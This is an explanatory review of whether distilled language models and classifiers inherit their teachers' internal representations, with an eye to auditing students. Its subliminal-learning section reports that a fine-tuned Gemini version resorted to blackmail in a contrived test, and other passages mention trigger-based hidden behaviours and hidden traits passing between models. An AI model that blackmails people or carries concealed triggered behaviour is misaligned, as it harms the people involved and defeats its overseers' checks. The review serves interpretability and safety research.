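Here u(y) and u′(y) are the two networks' logits for output y. Before comparing them, the researchers subtract the average logit for each input, which doesn't change the probabilities. If a student gives an output a probability of 0.000001 instead of 0.00001, this adds less than 0.00003 to the KL divergence but about 5 to the squared logit distance. In the five-spoke example, the squared distance is 5ρ², so it grows from 125 to 2,000 as ρ goes from 5 to 20, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

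A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m × μ)

Because the last layer is m-dimensional, the teacher's logits can vary in only m independent directions, and μ is their variance in the weakest of these. When d is zero, mean CCA is 1, consistent with the identifiability theorem. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens as the squared distance grows relative to μ. If m is 1,000 and μ is 0.5, a squared distance of 50 guarantees a mean CCA of at least 0.9, while a squared distance of 500 guarantees nothing.

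Nielsen and colleagues prove a similar result for individual concepts. If a linear probe on the teacher's last layer gives the exact probability of each value of a concept, then the best linear probe on the student has a KL divergence from those probabilities of at most ½a²d². The number a is large when the teacher probe's directions are hard to build from the teacher's unembeddings, so the guarantee is weaker for concepts that have less effect on the teacher's logits.

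Students are often narrower than their teachers, and then the logit distance can't be zero. If the teacher's last layer has m dimensions and the student's has m′, the squared distance is at least the sum of the teacher's m − m′ smallest variances, measured around zero rather than the mean. A student that matches the logits as well as its width allows will lose the teacher's lowest-variance directions, which may include those for rare concepts.

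The remaining question is whether a small KL divergence also guarantees a small logit distance. It does if neither network ever gives any output a probability below some minimum, τ (which must be less than 1/3):

2 × KL ≤ d² ≤ (4 × (log τ)² / τ) × KL

The first inequality means that a student with nearly the right logits also has nearly the right probabilities. The second is the one that matters for ordinary distillation, and it is too weak to be useful. Take a minimum probability of 0.00001 and a KL divergence of 0.01, which would be a close match. The squared logit distance can then be as high as

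4 × 11.5² / 0.00001 × 0.01 ≈ 530,000

Spread over 50,000 tokens, this allows a typical error of 3.3 per logit, enough to multiply or divide a token's odds by 26. With a last layer 1,000 dimensions wide, the limit on mean CCA would be uninformative unless the logits' variance exceeded 530 even in the direction where they vary least.

These assumptions are also generous, because with 50,000 tokens the minimum probability can't be higher than 0.00002 and is usually much lower. If it were 0.00000001, the limit would rise to about 1.4 billion. Nielsen and colleagues show that a better proof would not improve the limit much, because its dependence on 1/τ is already close to the best possible.

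### Students that match probabilities and students that match logits

To test whether this matters in practice, Nielsen and colleagues distilled small classifiers using three different losses. One group of students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and a second minimised the sum of absolute differences between the logits. A third group, which minimised squared differences, gave similar results to the second. For each dataset, they trained five teachers and, for each teacher, five students of each kind.

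The first dataset consists of points on a plane, arranged in spirals and divided into seven classes. The second, CIFAR-100, contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The third contains artificial images of 33 species of bird, each altered in one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the breast or the shape of the beak. The last layers had 2, 50 and 10 dimensions respectively.

| Dataset | What the student matched | Accuracy | Mean CCA with the teacher | KL divergence from the teacher |
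|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | Probabilities | 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.046 |
| Spirals | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 48.0% | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 49.2% | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Birds | Probabilities | 92.9% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Birds | Logits | 92.2% | 0.99 | 0.15 |

In each dataset, the two kinds of student classified about equally well, but those that matched logits had representations much closer to the teacher's.

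The bird experiment gives the most direct evidence about concepts. The teachers had learned to encode both the species and the altered attribute, and a linear probe on their last layer identified the attribute 92% of the time. The students learned only from the teachers' outputs for the 33 species. A probe identified the attribute 75% of the time in students that matched logits, but only about 6% of the time in students that matched probabilities. Guessing would give 3%.

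A student can learn the attribute from outputs that don't include it because the teacher distinguishes more species than its representation has dimensions. Almost any change in this ten-dimensional representation therefore changes the logits of some species, even if those species remain very unlikely. Another experiment, which varied the width of the students' last layer, suggests why students that matched probabilities lost this information. They needed only three dimensions to identify species as accurately as the teacher, while students that matched logits needed at least six. Identifying species evidently requires only part of the information in the teacher's representation, and minimizing the KL divergence does little to make a student learn the rest.

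These experiments don't isolate the theoretical problem. The counterexample concerns students that are very close to their teachers in KL divergence, and none of the students trained to match probabilities came nearly as close as the extreme cases in the simulation. For the spirals and the birds, the students that matched logits had a lower KL divergence than those trained to minimise it, so some of the difference in representations may come from less successful training. CIFAR-100 is the fairest comparison because the KL divergences were nearly equal, and mean CCA still differed by 0.25.

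The KL objective in these experiments also lacked the high temperature that Hinton and colleagues used to make unlikely outputs count for more. With k outputs and a temperature T that is large compared with the logits, the KL divergence is approximately d² / (2kT²), where d is the distance between the teacher's and student's logits, so minimizing it is nearly the same as minimizing the squared logit distance. Distillation at a high temperature should therefore preserve more of the teacher's representation than these results suggest.

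Matching logits can also waste part of a student's capacity, because the teacher's scores for very unlikely outputs may be mostly noise that the student then has to copy.

Training on text the teacher wrote is further from logit matching than any of these methods. A token with a probability of 0.00001 appears about once in every 100,000 similar contexts, so the text contains almost no information about how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens.

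### Why trained networks are often similar anyway

Nielsen and colleagues accept that networks trained in the ordinary way are often linearly similar, even though the theory allows them not to be. Ordinary training also minimises a KL divergence, here from the distribution of the training data, so by their argument it shouldn't guarantee similarity. They suggest that something else must contribute, such as how networks learn early in training.

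Network size may also matter. In the 2025 paper's experiments on simple two-dimensional tasks, wider networks had more similar representations, and the similarity varied less from pair to pair. The hidden layers ranged from 16 to 256 neurons, with 20 seeds for each width. Roeder and colleagues also found more similarity in larger networks. The counterexample shows that two networks can have nearly the same outputs and unrelated representations, but not that training often leads to such pairs.

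The distillation experiments are more worrying, because those students came from ordinary training and still lost the teacher's concepts. But the experiments were very small. The largest teacher was ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, and none of the networks was a language model. The narrow last layers may also exaggerate the problem. In two dimensions, the classes have to lie around a circle in some order, and many orders work about equally well. With thousands of dimensions, a network has room to place cats near dogs, horses and lions all at once, so its arrangement can be less arbitrary.

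The bird attributes were also an unfavourable case, since a student could name the species without encoding them. A language model, however, must encode whether a text is French to predict almost every word of it, so a student that failed to do this would have a high KL divergence from its teacher. The experiments are therefore a better guide to concepts that rarely affect the likely outputs than to broad ones like "French text".

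### Arithmetic networks with different features

Networks trained on simple mathematical tasks provide a further test, because researchers can often work out everything such a network does. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations in which performing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Examples include the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and addition on a clock face with n hours.

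In every case they examined, the network appeared to use the same algorithm:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into matrices, M(a) and M(b).
2. Multiply the matrices. Their product is M(ab), the matrix for the correct answer.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply M(ab) by the inverse of M(c) and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is the logit, and it is highest when c is correct.

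Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices. For a clock face with n hours, one set rotates the plane by a/n of a full circle for each number a, and others rotate it k times as far, where k is the frequency. The logit for an answer c is then 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n). A network can use one set of matrices or combine several.

Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination, and found this algorithm throughout. But the networks didn't all use the same matrices. The researchers compared 50 networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects and differed only in their seeds. Most used two sets of matrices, usually the same two, but some used different sets or more than two. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow common principles, and against strong universality, in which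 they learn the same features.

This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorem, because networks that agree on the correct answers can still differ in their other logits. On a clock face with 59 hours, a network that used only frequency 3 would give its next-highest logits to answers 20 hours from the correct one. With frequency 17, those answers would be 7 hours away. A student that learned only the correct answers could use either frequency, but one that reproduced the teacher's logits exactly would need the teacher's frequencies, because no combination of other frequencies gives the same pattern.

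The dispute over the clock and the pizza, in which networks seemed to do the same addition by two different methods, also involves logits. In the analysis of Zhong and colleagues, the two methods give an answer c these logits, where w = 2πk/59:

- adding angles: cos(w(a + b − c))
- averaging points: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer always has the highest logit, but in the second method its lead depends on how far apart a and b are. The extra factor is 1 when they are equal, but it can fall to about 0.03 when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average then lies close to the centre, where it is hard to tell which slice it is in. Combining several circles reduces this problem. When the researchers limited one network using the second method to a single circle, it answered 32.8% of problems correctly, compared with 91.4% when it had three.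 A network using the first method answered all of them correctly with three circles.

Like Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that both kinds of network run the same algorithm, but it describes that algorithm more abstractly. In both "clock" and "pizza" networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In one group from a "pizza" network, for example, a neuron active for a number is also active for the numbers 4 above and below it. Each group narrows down the answer, and together the groups identify it, much as one can identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

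It's also unclear how universal the circles are. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks arranged numbers in a circle, and calls this a robust regularity. But in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular arrangements. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers left these networks out of their main analysis, so the published examples may make the circle look more universal than it is.

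These tasks are unusual in having several solutions that work equally well. Natural language probably offers fewer such choices, because its patterns differ greatly in how common and useful they are. Still, the results show that networks with the same training data, architecture and accuracy can learn different features.

### When one predictor must share another's variables

John Wentworth and David Lorell approach the problem differently in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two predictors that assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They then ask when one predictor's variable must be a function of the other's. (Statisticians call such variables latent, but they are not the latents of an SAE.)

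Divide the observations into two parts, such as the first and second halves of a document. Let V be a hidden variable in the first predictor and W one in the second. Two conditions are enough:

- Redundancy: each half of the document on its own is enough to determine V.
- Mediation: once W is known, neither half gives any further information about the other.

The language of a document roughly satisfies the first condition, since a reader can tell from either half whether the document is in French. The second condition requires W to capture everything the halves have in common, including language, topic and style.

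Under these conditions, W determines V. Once W is known, the two halves are independent of each other. V can be computed from either half alone, so given W, it must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so V has a single possible value for each value of W.

The conclusion still holds approximately if the conditions do. Suppose each half leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about V, and the halves still share at most ε bits of information once W is known. Then W leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about V. This tolerance is an advantage over the identifiability theorem, but Wentworth and Lorell still assume that the two predictors agree on the probabilities of the observations. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. If both predictors have a natural latent, each latent can be computed from the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove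 that no more general conditions guarantee this without further assumptions.

For distillation, the argument applies best to concepts that leave traces throughout a text. A student needs information from the first half of a document about which language it is in to predict the second half well. A concept that appears in only one sentence, such as a particular error in an argument, isn't redundant in this sense, so a second predictor may not represent it.

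Even for "French text", the guarantee does not imply that the network has a corresponding feature. A feature is a neuron or a direction, but the guarantee allows V to be any function of W, however complicated. A transformer can also satisfy the mediation condition trivially, because it keeps activations for every earlier token. If these preserve the text, they determine its language whether or not the network has a feature for French.

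## What is found inside distilled students

Since outputs can match closely without forcing representations to match, researchers have to look inside students to learn what they share with their teachers. A high similarity score isn't enough, because separately trained networks are often similar too. Isolating the effect of distillation takes a third network, a control with the student's size and design that never sees the teacher. The effect is then

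similarity(student, teacher) − similarity(control, teacher)

Few studies include such a control, and most of those that do concern small image classifiers.

### Students and untaught controls

*What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) comes closest to this design. Kang and Kim trained 20 large teachers, 20 smaller students and 20 controls on the photographs of CIFAR-100. The controls had the same architecture as the students but learned only from the labels. Kang and Kim used the 50 strongest principal components of each network's last hidden layer as candidate features. They grouped components that correlated across networks and recorded which images activated each group.

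| Networks compared | Features in common |
|---|---|
| Students and teachers | 170 |
| Students and controls | 132 |
| Controls and teachers | 96 |

The students shared 170 features with their teachers, while the controls, trained without those teachers, shared 96 with them. Since at most 96 of the 170 can also occur in the controls, at least 74 occur only in the students and teachers. The students also had more in common with their teachers than with controls of the same design. A larger set of features in the students can't explain this, because the controls used more features per image (71, compared with 60 for the students and 59 for the teachers). Many of the controls' extra features were active on only a few images, and the students mostly lacked these.

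This is good evidence that distillation can pass on features. But a feature counts as present if any of the 20 networks in a group uses it, so we can't tell how many features a particular student shares with its own teacher. Principal components are directions of high variance, which may not correspond to concepts that people can name, and keeping only 50 of them leaves out weak features.

Older comparisons of whole representations suggest that distillation's effect depends on layer depth and architecture. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) used CCA to compare a teacher with two students, one distilled and one trained without distillation. The students were about equally similar to the teacher in the early layers, and distillation made a difference only in the deeper ones. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) used CKA and found that distillation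 made intermediate layers more similar when the teacher and student shared an architecture family. Matching the teacher's output probabilities had a larger effect than matching one of its earlier layers.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, extended the comparison to language. They trained pairs of students that differed only in whether they learned from the teacher or from the true labels, and varied the amount of training data. On images, the distilled students' last hidden layers had a higher CKA with the teacher's than the label-trained students' did, especially when data were scarce. The two students in a pair have the same width, so chance similarity should affect both about equally. Distilled students with different seeds also resembled each other more than any other pair of networks did. At least some of these students learned at a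 temperature of 20, which is close to matching logits. Nielsen and colleagues found that matching logits better preserved the teacher's representation.

On language, however, distilled students were often less similar to the teacher than students trained on ordinary text. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that distillation may work differently there. Distillation may have failed to increase similarity because ordinary text already provides a lot of information about which tokens are plausible in a given context, whereas an image label names only one class. That wouldn't explain why similarity fell, though. The language models were small, so the result may not hold for large ones, but it is a reason not to assume that findings on image classifiers apply to language models.

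With 10% of CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61%, but with the full dataset it raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Similarity to the teacher's features followed the same trend. A student seems to take most from its teacher when it has little else to learn from, so a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large amount of data, may take less.

### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

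*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison inside language models. The teacher is GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and the student is DistilGPT-2, which has six layers of the same width. DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it by copying every other layer of GPT-2, then trained it on both text and the teacher's probabilities.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka computed debiased CKA on 1,000 short stories, averaging each story's activations over its tokens. They matched layers either by relative depth, so that the student's last layer corresponds to the teacher's last, or by number, so that it corresponds to the teacher's sixth:

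| Layers matched by | Early | Middle | Late | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.9998 | 0.967 | 0.790 | 0.921 |
| Number | 0.9998 | 0.908 | 0.314 | 0.752 |

The student therefore goes through roughly the same sequence of representations as its teacher in half as many steps. But the study has no control, and the copied layers probably account for much of the similarity. The researchers also ran SAEs trained on GPT-2 directly on the student's activations. At matched middle and late layers, the latents' activations in the two models had an average correlation of about 0.53, although the activations were about half as strong in the student. In McCann's Pythia models, which had different random starts, the corresponding correlation was at most 0.08 before a rotation aligned the two spaces. DistilGPT-2 evidently still uses GPT-2's coordinates, which it would be very unlikely to do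 if it had started from scratch.

The same test shows that CKA can be high even when individual features correlate weakly. In the lowest layer, CKA was 0.9998, but the average correlation between latents was 0.34.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka examined two well-studied circuits to find out whether the student also computes in the same way as its teacher. Both circuits rely on attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. One identifies indirect objects. Given "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In GPT-2, "name-mover" heads in the upper layers attend to the name that should come next and copy it to the output. The researchers found no head in the student that did this. They suggest that the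 student may choose the name that appears more often, but they didn't test this.

The other circuit compares years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The student did nearly as well as its teacher (87.3% against 94.0%). In GPT-2, a head in layer 9 attends to the last two digits of the starting year. A head in the student's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the mechanism moved to a lower layer in the student, and that circuits are preserved in distillation if they fit within the student's depth.

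The student's head may have been copied from the teacher and stayed in place during training. Layers are numbered from 0, so copying every other layer of GPT-2 down from the top would make the student's layer 4 a copy of the teacher's layer 9. The two heads also have the same number within their layers. If the head was copied, its survival is weak evidence about what a student learns from a teacher's outputs.

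The starting weights also complicate the explanation for the lost circuit. Some of its name-mover heads are in layers 9 and 11 of GPT-2, which the developers probably copied into the student, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat all 19 of the circuit's heads in the upper six layers as missing. The student may have had these name-mover heads at first and then lost their function, perhaps because the layers that supplied their input were gone. It is also unclear whether distillation caused the loss. A six-layer model trained without a teacher might fail at the task too, and DistilGPT-2 is weaker overall, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) about 50% higher than GPT-2's.

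Haskins and Adams studied the same pair on number sequences hidden among other words. GPT-2 typically assigned the correct next number about 450 times the probability of repeating the last one, and DistilGPT-2 about 40 times. In each model, the researchers found a small circuit that retained about 80% of this lead (measured in logits) when they disabled everything else. The student relied more heavily on fewer components, and some of them combined functions that were separate in the teacher. It had no counterpart to a head in GPT-2's layer 1 that tracks earlier numbers in the sequence.

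They saw similar restructuring in BERT and DistilBERT, and in Llama-3.1-8B and a student half its size. They also report similar patterns of transfer for indirect objects in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with the complete loss that Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe. All three students began with layers from their teachers, so these comparisons should, if anything, overstate how much a student with its own starting weights would share. The comparisons show that even starting with a teacher's layers doesn't guarantee the same circuits.

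### The same student before and after distillation

A pretrained student's state before distillation can serve as another kind of control. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher that had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers were interested in "thought anchors", sentences that have an unusually large influence on the rest of a chain of reasoning. In each model, they picked out the attention heads that repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences. Both models then read 128 of the teacher's reasoning texts, and each sentence received a score for how much attention those heads paid to it from several sentences later. The table shows how well the two models' scores agreed on mathematics problems (MATH) and on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

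| | MATH, rank correlation | MATH, overlap of top five | MMLU, rank correlation | MMLU, overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| After distillation | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On the mathematics problems, it corresponds to about 2.5 shared sentences out of five before distillation and 2.9 after.

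Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors. But most of the agreement existed before distillation, which closed only 27% of the remaining gap to a perfect rank correlation on MATH and 12% on MMLU. The rise could also come from practice with long reasoning texts in general. Training a second student on another teacher's texts would show whether it does. The initial correlation of 0.70 may not reflect shared concepts either, because both models read the same sentences, and simple properties such as a sentence's length or position might attract attention in any transformer. The measurement is a useful warning against crediting distillation with everything a student and teacher share, but it concerns where models attend rather than which features they have.

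How similar a student's representations already are to its teacher's also depends on the models' history. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured CKA between a 1.5-billion-parameter student and two groups of possible teachers before distillation. CKA with teachers of the same size and lineage was high in most layers and fell somewhat near the output. It dropped sharply in the middle layers with larger teachers that other developers had trained separately, even though all the models were based on Qwen designs.

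They then tested whether teaching the student the teachers' hidden activations adds anything to teaching it their outputs. On a scale where 0 is the student's original performance and 1 is the best teacher's on each test, the results were:

| What the student matched | Teachers of the same lineage | Separately developed teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Last layer's activations only | 0.64 | −0.05 |
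| Last layer's activations at first, then outputs | 0.99 | 0.26 |

Matching both outputs and activations worked best with both groups of teachers, so the student could learn more from them in the same 62 training steps than it did by matching outputs alone. With the separately developed teachers, matching activations alone made the student slightly worse than before. One likely reason is that its output weights had not been trained on the altered activations. Making a student's representation more like its teacher's therefore doesn't ensure that the student can use it.

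### Why a pretrained student may keep its own features

Research on fine-tuning suggests why distillation might change a pretrained student so little. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied language models fine-tuned to have specific behaviours, such as a hidden response to a trigger. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and found that fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining.

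Training changes weights in small steps, and connecting an existing "French text" neuron more strongly to a new response takes fewer changes than building a detector for French from nothing. Removing features also seems difficult. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it.

This fits the expectation that a Llama student of DeepSeek-R1 mostly keeps Llama's features. However, Shone and Dunlap studied models with narrow new behaviours, and training on a large set of reasoning samples could change more.

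There is some evidence that distillation reshapes a language model's feature space and produces specialised reasoning mechanisms. Haskins and Adams attribute this finding to *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025), which used crosscoders. These are similar to SAEs but learn one dictionary for several models. Since SAEs differ even between seeds, a direction that looks new could also be an old feature that the dictionary splits differently. The two results are compatible if students add some features for reasoning while keeping most of those they had.

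### How closely students match their teachers' outputs

Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that students often fail to match their teachers' outputs even when they have the capacity to do so, although the arguments for shared representations depend on a good match. In Haskins and Adams's summary, students fall short because the training objective is hard to optimise. Stanton and colleagues also found that a student can perform well without closely matching its teacher.

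Lanzillotta and colleagues revisited this with smaller training sets. Their students never agreed with the teacher on every test input either, but those that agreed more often gained more accuracy from distillation. Even incomplete imitation therefore seems to help when data are scarce.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used stricter controls. In their main experiments, the student had the teacher's architecture and starting weights, so it could in principle have become an exact copy. They compared its outputs with those of two other kinds of network that also had the same start:

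- One learned from the labels alone, with the training examples in a different order.
- The other went through distillation with an uninformative teacher that gave every answer the same probability.

Knowledge counted as transferred only if the student matched the real teacher significantly better than both controls did. Across more than 4,000 networks for images, sound and text, distillation sometimes passed this test, but the gain was often marginal and varied between datasets. The uninformative teacher frequently improved accuracy the most, so better performance after distillation is weak evidence that a student has learned anything specific to its teacher.

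When transfer was substantial, it increased agreement on the teacher's mistakes more than agreement on its correct answers. Part of this difference may arise because agreement on correct answers has less room to rise. For example, if a control agrees with the teacher on 95% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, distillation can add at most 5 percentage points to agreement on correct answers but up to 70 to agreement on mistakes. Shared mistakes are also better evidence of transfer, since two networks can reach the same correct answers independently.

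Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that higher temperatures reduced transfer. This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a high temperature brings distillation closer to matching logits. A possible explanation is that the teacher's effect on each training step shrinks roughly with the square of the temperature. Hinton and colleagues recommended multiplying the teacher's part of the loss by T² to compensate, but the formula Mason-Williams and colleagues give doesn't include this factor. Their students may therefore have learned more from the labels at high temperatures.

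### Subliminal learning

In one unusual case, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait that its training data don't appear to contain. In their best-known example, a language model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers develops the same preference. The effect occurs mainly when the two models share a starting point. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) includes this condition in its description of the effect.

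A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that both models start with weights w, and that training has changed the teacher's to w + δ, where δ is small. For a given input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its dot product with δ:

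δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. It takes the student closer whenever the teacher's outputs on that input have changed. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different and the gap between its outputs and the teacher's also reflects their different starts.

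*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher model a trait by adding a steering vector to its activations, then trained students on the teacher's text. For every trait tested, training changed the students' activations in a direction similar to the change the vector caused. The similarity was greater than in comparisons with random vectors or the vectors for other traits. The changes were similar even when the student didn't visibly adopt the trait, so tests of behaviour can miss an internal direction that a student has acquired from its teacher.

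The signal is faint, and demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a hidden vector from its small, noisy effects on the teacher's text. Errors that are barely noticeable in any single training step can dominate the final result. Rescaling the directions according to how strongly they affect the model's outputs brought the recovered vector much closer to the teacher's.

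Engels and Nanda describe a related problem in a version of Google's Gemini that had only gone through fine-tuning on example responses. The model was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both behaviours came largely from the teacher, the model that wrote the responses. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's responses removed the behaviours, but leaving the prompts out did not. The cause is uncertain, since a teacher can also pass on a trait through mild examples that filters miss.

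DeepSeek-R1 and its Llama students don't share a starting point, so the calculation gives no reason to expect hidden traits to pass between them. The students could still learn whatever the teacher's text expresses openly, including its style of reasoning.

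## How strong a prior convergence gives about a distilled student

Suppose that researchers have found a concept in a teacher but haven't yet looked inside its student. The evidence on convergence suggests an argument that the student has the concept too:

1. Separately trained networks share most of their features.
2. A student is at least as close to its teacher as a separately trained network is.
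3. The concept is typical of the features that researchers have matched between networks.
4. Therefore, the student probably has the concept.

Even if all the premises are true, "most" only puts the probability above one half. How far above depends on the concept and on how developers trained the student.

### Testing the premises

The claim that separately trained networks share most of their features is best supported when frequent features count for more than rare ones. Ognev and colleagues found that four language models shared about four fifths of their regularly used latents, though their method favours shared latents. Matching separately trained SAEs directly finds far fewer counterparts, but it misses many. Correcting for the misses gives estimates ranging from a quarter of all features to nearly all of them, depending on the assumed error rates.

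Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, got results less favourable to feature sharing. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 latents on four chat models from different developers, then fitted a linear map from these latents to the activations of a fifth model. The map left 59% of the variance unexplained when the fifth model was Mistral-7B and 73% when it was Qwen2.5-7B. Much of this is ordinary reconstruction error, because dictionaries that did include these models still left 35% and 53% unexplained. The differences, 24 and 20 percentage points, are better estimates of how much the other models' features couldn't explain. Even these may be too high, since the four models could have features that the dictionary left out.

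Whether a student is at least as close to its teacher as another network would be depends on its starting weights. A pretrained student already is a separately trained network, which distillation then changes. Let p be the probability that it has the concept beforehand, l the probability that distillation destroys a concept it has, and g the probability that distillation adds one it lacks. Afterwards, the probability is

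p′ = p(1 − l) + (1 − p)g

The premise holds if distillation adds a concept as often as it removes one. With p = 0.64 and a 5% chance of removing a concept that is present, this requires a 9% chance of adding one that is absent. For a concept that nearly every language model has, p is close to 1, so distillation can rarely add it, and the student's chance of having it depends almost entirely on how often distillation removes it.

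Distillation may destroy little of what a base model already represents. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the students that DeepSeek-AI had made by training those models on DeepSeek-R1's text. Distillation had rotated the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one), which was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by at most 0.011. A linear probe's score depends on only one direction, so movement at right angles to that direction has no effect. The result shows that the students kept a concept they already had, but because Tsatsos did not examine DeepSeek-R1, it does not show that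 they share the concept with their teacher.

A student that starts from random weights has to get its features through the teacher's outputs, so it can end up less similar to the teacher than a separately trained network would be. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with "unlearning" methods. A little fine-tuning on Korean text quickly restored the model's Korean, so it had evidently kept much of that ability. But when they trained a randomly initialised student on this model's outputs, the student relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. A separate network trained on the original text would have learned Korean, so in this respect it would have been closer to the teacher than the student was.

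That case is extreme because the researchers deliberately hid the ability. In ordinary distillation, Kang and Kim's image classifiers shared far more features with their teachers than controls trained without a teacher did. In language models, however, Lanzillotta and colleagues often found that distilled students were less similar to the teacher than students trained on ordinary text. Theory doesn't settle whether students resemble their teachers, because two networks can have almost no KL divergence between their outputs and still have unrelated representations.

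The weakest assumption is that the concept is typical. In the earlier illustration, where matching detects common features far more reliably than rare ones, an observed match rate of 0.20 implies that 62% to 68% of the common features have a counterpart, but the share of rare features with one could be anything. The average therefore gives very little information about a rare concept, and auditors are often interested in rare concepts.

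However, researchers can only find a concept in a teacher if their tools detect it, and those tools more readily detect features that fire often and strongly. A concept found in a general search of the teacher is therefore probably more common, and more widely shared, than a randomly chosen feature. This reasoning doesn't apply to a concept that researchers found by writing special examples of it.

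The argument is therefore fairly strong when the concept is common and the student was pretrained, and weak when the concept is rare, especially if the student was trained from scratch. Even if the student does share the concept, we can't infer its goals from that, because two networks can recognise the same property and act on it in opposite ways.

### What should raise or lower the prior

How often the concept occurs in training is probably the most useful thing to know. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, it tested whether one linear map could approximate the model's computation well enough that using the map to edit the subject's representation would change the answer as intended. The success rate of these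 edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the pretraining text. The edits succeeded in over 90% of cases once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds were similar early and late in training. Some relations passed 90% with fewer appearances, so a count below the threshold doesn't show that a model lacks the representation.

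DeepSeek-AI's students saw 800,000 samples two or three times. A concept present in one of every 100 samples would appear in 8,000 of them, while one present in one of every 10,000 would appear in only 80, which the student would see 160 to 240 times in total. The thresholds above come from facts in pretraining and may not apply to other concepts or to fine-tuning. Still, they suggest that the student will have to learn most rare concepts from its pretraining text, which was about 2 trillion tokens for OLMo-7B. Frequency in the distillation data matters more for students trained from scratch, and for concepts that a teacher developed after pretraining, such as those specific to long reasoning.

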